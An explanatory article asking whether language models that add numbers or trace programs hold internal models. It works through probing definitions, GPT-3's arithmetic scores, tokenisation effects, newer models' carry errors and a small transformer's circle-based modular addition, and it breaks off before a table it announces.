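# Do language models that do arithmetic or run code have internal models?

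## What it would mean for a language model to have an internal model

Large language models are neural networks trained to continue text. Since OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, they have also answered arithmetic problems, and later models have stated what a program will output without running it, although nobody designed them for either task. Researchers disagree about how the models produce the right answers. Some hold that a model that adds correctly has an internal model of numbers, meaning a state inside the network that corresponds to the structure of what it computes and that the network uses to produce its output. Others suspect that the model relies on stored answers, or on a very large number of narrow rules that together cover most of the sums people ask for.

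Most of the literature uses the term "world model" for what this question calls an "internal model", and authors mean different things by it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term for internal simulators of an environment and reports that the field has no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. *Language Models as World Models?* (Andreas, 2025), a workshop talk, attributes some of the dispute to terminology and calls the most important questions empirical. Answering those questions still requires defining the term first, because the definition determines which experiments count as evidence.

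### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A number such as 4785 may be one token or several. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The model writes an answer one token at a time, running again on the lengthened text after adding each token.

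Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one next token. The numbers the model computes between input and output are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends.

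A forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps because the model has a fixed number of layers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, point out that a model cannot solve some inherently serial problems in a single forward pass but can solve them if it first writes out intermediate steps. The text that the model writes and then uses to reach its answer is called a scratchpad.

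Training only on next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. Researchers working with a base model often use few-shot prompting instead, which means putting a few solved examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern. The examples affect the model's answer only through its activations, because the weights do not change.

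Training a network to predict tokens does not rule out its having an internal model, because the training objective does not fully describe how the network works. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that such a network does nothing but predict tokens and so cannot have one. The objective does not guarantee an internal model either, so researchers examine the network's internals to find out whether it has one.

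A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a language model's activations. Without changing the model, they record its activations on many inputs for which they know the quantity, fit the function to these records, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each candidate value and predicts the value with the highest sum. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

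In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Millière and Buckner describe one in which researchers erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the matching verb.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. Researchers typically find one by intervening on components one at a time, then try to work out what each computes.

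### Four explanations of a correct sum

Suppose a model completes "47 + 85 =" with 132. The simplest explanation is lookup, in which the model retrieves a stored answer to the same question or a very similar one. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that converses by finding each remark in a giant database and returning the matching reply. Language models do memorise some of their training text word for word. A training corpus might well cover all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, millions of times more than the number of words in any corpus. A model that works by lookup should be right on sums that occur in its training text and nearly always wrong on the rest, and its wrong answers should often be the right answers to similar sums.

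A heuristic is a narrow rule that gives the right answer, or makes it more likely, for only some inputs. To add 47 and 85, a model might use one rule that favours answers ending in 2 when the last digits are 7 and 5, and another that favours answers within a few units of 130 when one number is just under 50 and the other is in the middle eighties. Neither rule is a method of addition, but together they single out 132. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network from an earlier generation that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its makers found that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in their data more often had one beside them.

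A model that relies on heuristics should still answer many unseen sums correctly, so success on unseen inputs does not rule out heuristics. Its accuracy should be high where the training data were dense and lower where few rules apply or where rules conflict, and small changes to the task should cause disproportionately large drops. Researchers at Harvard and MIT saw this in a model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Quanta Magazine reported that the model's performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random.

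An algorithm here means a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. In column addition, for example, you add the units, write down the last digit, carry the one if there is one, and repeat in the next column to the left. A network that has learned this procedure should be as accurate on unfamiliar sums as on familiar ones, within the stated kind. That kind may be limited to numbers of a certain length, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A network could run a general procedure for numbers of up to eight digits and fail at nine because it has too few layers, and that failure would be weak evidence against its having learned the algorithm. Errors that begin at a definite length, or occur only in long chains of carries, suggest that the network is running a procedure but lacks the layers to finish it. Errors scattered over easy sums are harder to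 reconcile with a learned procedure.

The fourth explanation is that the network tracks the program state as it works, meaning the current values of the variables and the line it has reached. Suppose a program sets x to 3, then y to x + 4, then x to twice y. After the first line x is 3, after the second y is 7, and after the third x is 14. A network that tracks and updates this state should handle new programs made of familiar steps in new orders. If it gets y wrong at the second line, its later answers should follow from the wrong y.

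These explanations can overlap, though they are sometimes debated as if they were exclusive. The carry in column addition is itself a small state. A single model may recall the answer to 2 + 2, apply rules of thumb to 47 + 85 and fail at anything longer. A network can also use heuristics to keep a state up to date, as seems to have happened in the best-known case.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The network saw only the names of the moves and learned to produce a legal next move. Later work found that its activations encode the contents of every square. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell describes a 2024 finding by a group of student researchers that the network arrives at this encoding through many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron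 implements the rule that square B4 is empty if the move B4 does not occur before the move A4 in the sequence. The rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the correct board. So whether a network tracks the state of the board and whether it follows an algorithm are separate questions.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the explanations, at least on inputs where they predict the same answer. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) show this formally in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, where two functions can solve a task equally well on all the data even though only one of them uses a representation of what generated the data. Some researchers still prefer a behavioural standard. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for domains with a finite number of states and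 fixed rules for moving between them. However, the definition most relevant to arithmetic and code concerns what happens inside the model.

### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that perfect accuracy is not enough to show that a network has a model. A program could predict every next tic-tac-toe board by looking up move sequences in a table, and they think it would not be useful to say that this program has a model of the game. They base their definition on the practice of probing instead. The definition has few parts, and adding two single digits can illustrate each of them.

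The world, W, is whatever the data come from, which in this example is the set of all ordered pairs of digits (a, b). An observation function, α, turns a state of the world into an input for the network, here by writing down the pair. The network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. If we split the network at some layer, the part before the split is a function f₁ from the input to that layer's activations, Z, and the part after it is a function f₂ from those activations to the output. Then f = f₂∘f₁, which means that f₁ runs first and f₂ runs on its result.

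Next, choose what the network supposedly models. Call it M. It is a simplified picture of the world, such as the carry, which is 1 when a + b reaches 10 and 0 otherwise. A modelling function φ₁ leads from the world straight to M, so that φ₁(7, 5) = 1 and φ₁(2, 5) = 0. A read-out function g leads from the activations to M. The layer contains a model of the world if

φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α

This equation means that two ways of getting the carry from the pair always give the same result. One is to calculate it directly. The other is to write the pair down (α), run the network as far as the cut (f₁), and read a value off the activations (g).

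The condition is useless without further limits. If g can be any function, one can call whatever it returns M and declare that the network models M. A sufficiently powerful g could also do the addition itself. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of "simple" functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The class for g is usually the linear functions, which makes g a linear probe. The class for φ₁ is easy to choose when the world is mathematical. When it isn't, they use functions that a person can describe in understandable terms, and they concede that this class is vague.

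Restricting probes to simple ones can change the result, as the Othello network shows. Researchers first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the probes did poorly. Probes with an extra layer reached about 98% accuracy, but they may have been computing part of the board themselves rather than reading it from the activations. Neel Nanda and collaborators then trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player who had just moved, and these reached 99.5%. The activations did represent the board in a simple form, but the first choice of M, which labeled squares by color, did not match it. A failed probe may therefore only mean that it was trained to predict the wrong quantity.

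No real network achieves exact equality, also. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and they take an imperfect fit as evidence for a model that explains only part of the behaviour, while heuristics may explain the rest.

### Why a carry proves little and a last digit proves more

Even when restricted to simple functions, the definition includes trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. The first is that the model must be learned. If g can read M from the activations, but an equally simple function h could read M directly from the input, then the layers in between have not made M any easier to read. Formally, no h in the simple class for X may satisfy h = g∘f₁.

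Addition shows how easily a researcher could make this mistake. Suppose the input is one-hot, so each digit is represented by ten numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for that digit. The pair (a, b) is then a list of twenty numbers with two 1s. A linear function multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so here it returns the weight for the first digit plus the weight for the second. If each position's weight equals the digit it represents, the function returns a + b, and there is a carry exactly when the result exceeds 9.5.

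So a linear probe finds the carry with perfect accuracy in the raw input, before the network has computed anything. This is also true for longer numbers. A carry out of the last three columns occurs exactly when the numbers in those columns add up to 1000 or more, which is again a weighted sum with a threshold, however long the chain of carries. Finding the carry with a probe on a language model's middle layers therefore shows that the network preserved information that was already in the input.

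The last digit of the sum is another matter. A linear probe for it needs ten scores, one for each candidate k from 0 to 9, and on one-hot digits every score has the form

sₖ(a, b) = uₖ(a) + vₖ(b)

with one term for the first digit and one for the second. Any constant can go into the first term. For 7 and 5, the score of the candidate 2 must beat all the others; for 7 and 6, the score of 3 must; and so on through all 100 pairs. No choice of the 200 weights achieves this, and the proof takes only some adding up.

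The scores of the right candidates for all 100 pairs add up to a total, T. If a is fixed and b runs from 0 to 9, the right candidate, which is the last digit of a + b, takes each value from 0 to 9 exactly once. For a = 7, it goes 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 and so on to 6. The terms for the first digit therefore include every uₖ(7) once and, over all values of a, every u weight once. By the same reasoning with b fixed, every v weight also appears once, so T is the sum of all 200 weights.

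We can repeat the addition with wrong candidates, replacing each right digit with the one above it (3 in place of 2 for the pair 7 and 5, with 0 following 9). As b runs from 0 to 9, the shifted candidate also takes each value exactly once, so the total is again T. If the probe were right on all 100 pairs, the right candidate would outscore the shifted one on every pair, and the first total would be larger than the second. Since the totals are equal, the probe must tie or fail on at least one pair.

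A linear probe on the input digits a and b can still find the last digit of their sum for all 55 pairs that don't produce a carry, by choosing the digit k with the highest score k(a + b) − k²/2, which is the k nearest to a + b. Middling accuracy at a later layer therefore needs to be compared with what the same kind of probe achieves on the input. If a linear probe reads the last digit perfectly from some layer, though, the layers before it must have combined the two digits in a way that no linear function of the input can match.

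The same caution applies to less tidy data. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of countries, capitals and social relations. Other researchers have found linear maps of real geography inside language models, but Li and colleagues comment that more work is needed to show that the models learned them. When the input and the activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison of linear functions, they suggest passing the input through a random function instead of f₁ and checking whether a probe does as well on the output as on the activations.

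Their second condition, which they call "emergent", is that no simple function can read M off the output. If one could, the task itself would nearly force the network to represent M, and finding it would be no surprise. The last digit of a sum passes the first condition but fails this one in any network trained to output that digit. A network that adds three digits and outputs only the last digit of the total avoids this problem. The last digit of the sum of the first two is not linear in the input, by the proof above, and the output does not reveal it: 7 + 5 + 0 and 4 + 5 + 3 both end in 2, but their running totals after two digits end in 2 and 9. If a probe finds that intermediate digit in the network's activations, it meets both conditions.

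A layer could still hold the running total in activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. The causal condition therefore requires that some aspect of the output depend on M as the hypothesis says it does. In symbols, if A is that aspect and h now stands for the function that picks it out of the output, there must be a function φ₂ from M to A such that h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at 0 and positive ones when they held it at 1. For the three digits, the test would be to shift the stored running total from 2 to 3 and see whether the answer goes up by one.

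A quantity that fails the first condition can pass this one. The carry, for example, is already there in the digits, but a network may well use it, and an intervention could show that it does. Millière and Buckner add a test based on the network's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 47 + 85 with 122, the result of forgetting the carry. If a probe on the carry reads 0 in that forward pass, and setting it to 1 changes the answer to 132, there is good though not conclusive reason to say that the model represented the carry incorrectly, and not just that something in it went wrong.

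Li and colleagues call the model causally complete when M fully determines the output. They expect that nobody will find a complete model in a system like ChatGPT, but say it may be possible in small networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face). They speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is a local model, which operates only on some kinds of input.

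Their example of a local model comes from an experiment on written instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. In *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture at a summer course, Andreas (2024) reports that probes recovered the contents of a beaker about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that no beaker ever changes. He adds that follow-up work got most of the way to the probes' accuracy by tracking only which beakers had been emptied. He took the remaining gap as slight evidence of something more than this tracking, and described the overall picture as messy.

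### Stronger meanings of "model"

Li and colleagues set out to find the weakest definition of an internal model that is still interesting. Their definition covers how a state is represented but not what happens to the state when something acts on it, which they leave to future work. A network could therefore meet all their conditions for the values of a program's variables without any general ability to run the program forward.

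Mitchell sets a stricter standard. The mental models she thinks are central to human understanding are "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causes and yield predictions. The Othello network does not meet this standard. She grants that its board state is causal and relevant to the task, and says that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. But the network relies on a large collection of local rules, which is not compressed and would be no use on a ten-by-ten board. A language model that kept a correct running total but updated it with several hundred special cases would also fail the standard. Whether to call such a representation a model depends on what one wants to use the word for, but someone who wants to predict how the system will behave on unfamiliar inputs has good reason to side with Mitchell.

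Andreas treats having an internal model as a matter of degree, and sorts models by the questions they let a user answer. In a 2024 lecture, he uses models of the solar system as an example. A map shows the planets' sizes and distances from the sun, so a user can answer many questions that nobody wrote down beforehand, but can't work out where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show where they will be. It can't show what would happen if Mars and the Earth changed places, because the orbits are built into the gears. Answering arbitrary questions of this kind requires a full physical simulation, which takes far more work to set up and run. Andreas first proposed the scale in an essay, also from 2024, which according to Mitchell starts one step lower, with a table of stored answers.

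Li and colleagues say that their definition covers only the map, not the later stages. For programs, the scale would run from a network that holds the current values of the variables, to one that can update them line by line, to one that can also predict what the program would have printed under a different rule for addition. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries in ordinary text generation, and thought that tools or a scratchpad might move them up the scale.

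Zhang and colleagues say that a network learns a world model if its representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation. Recovering them from the data alone is impossible in general, because many different sets of variables fit equally well. They prove that a bias towards simple functions can make recovery possible, but only in a network that learns many tasks. For a single task, a direct solution that skips the hidden variables is never more complex than one that uses them, but with enough suitable tasks, a shared representation of those variables becomes the simpler solution. The theorems assume an idealised learner and a particular measure of complexity, so they do not establish what any actual language model does, but they give a reason to expect that a network trained only to add might differ internally from one trained on all kinds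 of text.

These definitions also differ in how much they require a system to do with a model. It may have to produce, mutate, merge or reason over models, and each of these operations needs its own test. Producing a model means coming to have one or writing one down, for example as a rule or a program. Mutating a model means changing one part of it and carrying the consequences through the rest. Merging models means joining two of them so that the result can be used to answer questions that need both. Reasoning over a model means using it to answer questions, simulate steps or plan.

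Success at one operation does not guarantee success at the others. Andreas reports an intervention that made a language model name Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the chief executive of Apple, but did not change what the model represented about Google. He compares the edit to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest of the map to adjust.

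## GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020

OpenAI did not train GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, specifically for arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested its arithmetic with ten sets of 2,000 random problems each. Eight sets covered the addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits, in questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" One asked for the product of two numbers below 100, and one for a calculation on three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In the main condition, GPT-3 saw 50 solved examples before each question and had to answer immediately, without a scratchpad.

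GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and 98.9% of two-digit subtraction problems. With three digits, it solved 80.2% of addition problems and 94.2% of subtraction problems. Its accuracy on both operations fell to 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems and 21.3% of problems combining operations on three single-digit numbers.

Lookup does not easily explain this pattern. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 to add or multiply, and 9,000 possible calculations on three single digits. If GPT-3 had retrieved stored answers, it should have done about equally well on all three tests, unless people write down two-digit sums far more often than the other two kinds of problem. But a product or a two-step calculation requires more intermediate results than a sum, and GPT-3 had nowhere to write them.

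Brown and colleagues also tested seven smaller versions of the model, and none came close. The largest of these, with 13 billion weights, scored 55.5% on two-digit addition, 8.4% on three-digit addition and 7% on the products. The improvement between 13 and 175 billion weights looks sudden partly because this step, a factor of 13, is by far the widest between neighbouring sizes in the series, and partly because all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps. It is therefore weak evidence that the network acquired a method of adding somewhere between those sizes. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit sum right independently, accuracies of 8.4% and 80.2% correspond to 44% and 93% per digit, which is still a large improvement but from a much higher starting point. The size at which models succeed also varies. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% on simple additions for LLaMA 3 8B, an open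 model from Meta with 8 billion weights, though on a different set of problems.

### Did GPT-3 look up the answers?

Brown and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that GPT-3 had not memorized the answers. They searched the training text for the three-digit problems in their tests, in the forms "a + b =" and "a plus b", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that in its wrong answers GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table".

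The search is good evidence against the simplest form of lookup, in which the model has stored the whole problem in one of those two phrasings. Sums also appear in text in other forms, such as invoices and tables. A commenter on an internet forum gave the example of a sentence about a breakfast with 200 calories from one food, 150 from another and 350 in all. But to account for the 80% of three-digit additions that GPT-3 got right, such passages would have to cover more than 90 times as many problems as the two phrasings did. Brown and colleagues report no search for two-digit addition, where GPT-3 scored 100%, and the training text may well have contained most of the 10,000 pairs.

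The missing carries are weaker evidence because, as another forum commenter replied, a model that had memorised only the 100 sums of single digits and applied them column by column would also forget to carry. The errors are therefore evidence against GPT-3 having memorised a large table of complete problems, but they are consistent with it having memorised single-digit sums. Brown and colleagues do not say how many of the wrong answers lacked a carry.

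At least one of GPT-3's errors looks like recall. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for 12345678 + 87654321, and it correctly answered 99999999. They then dropped the last digit of the second number, which makes the right answer 21111110, and GPT-3 answered 99999999 again. They guess that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second rarely. This is a single example, but a model that looked up answers would make this kind of error.

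A model that can't be looking up its answers may still lack a general algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained BART, an earlier language model, on sums in which both numbers and the answer had three digits. After only 1,600 examples, it was 99% accurate on new sums of this kind, so it wasn't recalling them. But a version with a perfect score on these sums got only 15 of 1,500 right when at least one of the numbers had two digits, as in 50 + 170, and none of 1,500 when the answer had four digits, as in 500 + 600. The model can't have failed on 50 + 170 because it had too few layers, since a shorter sum needs no more steps than a longer one.

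### What a rule without carries would score

The suggestion that GPT-3 added column by column and forgot to carry can be checked against its scores. Suppose a model adds each column separately and never carries. It writes only the last digit of each column's sum, except in the leftmost column, where it writes the whole sum. It would get 84 + 53 = 137 right but answer 122 instead of 132 for 47 + 85. This method gives the right answer only when every column except the leftmost adds up to 9 or less. Two random digits do so in 55 of 100 cases, so the model's accuracy on numbers with d random digits would be 0.55 to the power of d − 1.

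Brown and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the last column of the table is the author's own calculation.

| Digits | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 50 examples | Rule that never carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 100% | 55% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 80.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 25.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9–10% | 9% |

GPT-3 did far better on short sums than a rule that never carries. Even if it got every three-digit sum without a carry right, it must have solved about 72% of those that need one. So it sometimes failed to carry, as Brown and colleagues noticed, but it usually carried correctly on three-digit sums. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 11% for four-digit sums that need a carry.

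GPT-3 and the rule are about equally accurate on five-digit sums, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 was using the rule. A model that got each of the five digits right 62% of the time, for whatever reason, would also score 9%. When given only one example, GPT-3 did worse than the rule on four- and five-digit sums, so it cannot have been applying the rule consistently there. Sorting the five-digit problems by whether they need a carry would be a better test, because a model using the rule would get all the problems without a carry right and all the others wrong, but Brown and colleagues published only the totals.

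### The dispute over the 50 examples

Readers of the paper also disagreed about what the examples did for GPT-3. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post from May 2020, the blogger Nostalgebraist assumed for the sake of argument that the model was working out its answers and described two ways it might do so. It might have learned ordinary addition from its training text, in which case further examples should hardly help. Or it might use the examples to infer which formal system the questioner meant, out of all those the symbols could stand for. Nostalgebraist thought the second ability would be remarkable in a language model and doubted that GPT-3 had it. Nostalgebraist saw little sense in giving 50 examples on either account, because the fiftieth could rule out only perverse systems, such as ordinary addition in which "52" means 37.

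Several commenters believed that GPT-3 had the second ability. One pointed to how much examples in the prompt improved its scores. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 76.9% with no examples and 99.6% with one. On three-digit addition, it scored 34.2% with none, 65.5% with one and 80.2% with 50. Because the examples don't change the weights, the commenter concluded that GPT-3 must be detecting the pattern on the spot. Another argued that a general ability to reason was the simplest single explanation for GPT-3's success at arithmetic, analogies and the use of invented words.

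Accuracy on longer sums kept rising well after the first example, which doesn't fit the first account neatly but doesn't establish the second either. Examples could make GPT-3 more likely to use a method of addition it had learned in training, without enabling it to infer a new operation. Nostalgebraist proposed testing the model on "fake" arithmetics to tell the two accounts apart, and researchers later did something similar with arithmetic in other number bases.

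Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) ran a mild version of the test in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, addition questions with "plus" replaced by "#", so that it had to infer from the examples that it should add. With 16 examples, it got 26.2% of the sums right, compared with 88.6% when the question used "plus". GPT-J is much smaller than GPT-3 and may have been worse at this. Still, it could evidently add most of these numbers, but it usually failed to do so when the examples were its only clue to the operation.

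### Common numbers and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues tested whether a model adds and multiplies better with numbers that occur often in its training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the researchers used GPT-J, whose 800 gigabytes of training text are public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and had GPT-J add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. Then they compared its accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of the first numbers.

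With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the products right, and the difference between the two groups was 78 percentage points. For addition it got 88.2% right, with a difference of 17 points. The model was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number occurred within a few words of the correct answer, the differences between the groups grew to 90 points for products and 22 for sums.

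These gaps suggest that GPT-J relied at least partly on something narrower than an algorithm. They also show a limit of the GPT-3 paper's search for test problems in the training data. Training text can affect a model's answer without containing the whole problem, since the frequency of a single number predicts accuracy. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gaps.

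Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow that other factors may be involved. Difficulty is an obvious one, since the most common numbers tend to be small or round. Multiplying 10 × 37 takes fewer steps than 83 × 37, both for a person and for a network that runs a general procedure in a limited number of layers. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the difference between 23 and 24. The gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which it did with 99.6% accuracy after eight examples. This task requires only adding a zero to the end of the number, and the model seems to have learned to do that for every number in the test.

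### How tokens hide the columns

Column addition works on single digits, but GPT-3's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, did not split numbers that way. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, conclude that any addition algorithm GPT-3 had learned probably did not work digit by digit. They gave three solved examples to Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. It could add numbers in the usual format but failed when they put a comma or a space between all the digits, which does not change the sums. A scratchpad, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, helped considerably in the new format. The commas would hardly trouble someone who adds column by column, so the model's skill seems to have depended on the way numbers normally look in text.

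Later tokenisers divide numbers more regularly, but not always in a way that suits arithmetic. *IGC* (2025) describes the one in Meta's Llama 3.1, which groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. The token 123 stands for 123 ten-thousands in the first number and 123 hundred-thousands in the second. A model therefore has to take a number's length into account to compute the value of its first token.

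Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how this grouping affects addition in OpenAI's chat models. They wrote the same numbers with a comma before every third digit from the right, which forced the tokeniser to group the digits into thousands. With eight examples, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. The sums and the model's weights had not changed, so about nine-tenths of the original errors came from how the tokeniser had divided the numbers. A model that can add may therefore still fail at long addition because it lines up the wrong digits. The commas may also have helped because they are common between thousands in ordinary text, unlike the commas between single digits that Codex could not handle.

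### Longer numbers and newer models

Models released in 2024 and 2025 can add much longer numbers than GPT-3 could, but not reliably. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. Each model was given 100 problems for each length and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually computed the sum with a short program, and it made errors only when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

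Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted by a few places. GPT-5's errors were mostly misalignments, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, and at those lengths grouping from the right would give the same tokens.

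The other kind is a wrong carry in a borderline case. The model fails to carry when a column adds up to 10, so that 345 + 245 becomes 580, or carries when it adds up to 9, so that 345 + 244 becomes 599. In 2020 a forum commenter asked whether GPT-3 ever carried a 1 when it shouldn't, and these later models do. A rule that never carries would miss the carry just as often when a column adds up to 18 as when it adds up to 10. The errors are instead concentrated around 9 and 10, in both directions, which suggests that the models estimate whether a column reaches 10 and sometimes get it wrong.

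Bie and colleagues found that each borderline column goes wrong more or less independently, with some fixed probability p, so the chance of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ. In random numbers, 19 of every 100 columns on average add up to 9 or 10. By the author's calculation, a model that misjudged only 1% of these columns and made no other mistakes would get about 83% of 100-digit sums right. Accuracy can therefore decline on long sums even if the model's procedure handles almost every column correctly.

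Bie and colleagues restricted what the models wrote as their answer, but some of those models work through intermediate steps before answering, so the results do not show what those models can do without such steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports the percentage of problems in which the first 15 significant digits of the answer were right, with the least and the most written reasoning each model allows.

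| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

With little or no written reasoning, all four models do much better at addition than at multiplication, as GPT-3 did with two-digit numbers. Written steps help with both, but far more with multiplication, where the model can write down each partial product and read it back later. GPT-5's score of 97.8% therefore shows that it can multiply over many forward passes, but doesn't show that it can compute a long product internally. Even with the most reasoning it allows, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gets more than half of the products wrong, so having room for the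 steps doesn't guarantee that a model will complete them correctly.

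## Small networks trained only to add

A language model with billions of weights is hard to analyze, so several researchers have trained much smaller transformers only on addition. In the clearest case, researchers worked out from the weights which procedure the network had learned, then checked their account by altering the network.

### Learning to add on a clock face

That network did modular addition, in which counting restarts from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 is 1 more than 12. The last digit of an ordinary sum is the sum modulo 10.

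Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was one token, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56. They trained the network on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 ordered pairs of these numbers and kept the rest for testing. They trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights that keep reducing the error stay large.

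The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022. Looking up memorised answers can't explain the final accuracy, because the test pairs never appeared in training.

### The procedure inside the network

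The network turned out to place numbers on a circle. It represents the number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Since 113 steps of this size make a whole number of turns, 113 lands on the same point as 0, and the wrapping-round needs no separate step. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the identities

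cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention mechanism and the neurons after it compute these products. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right answer. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the score is a weighted sum of two values the network has already computed.

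For 3 + 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, one step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. The identities give a cosine of about −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle, the position of 2. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates for this frequency and two others.

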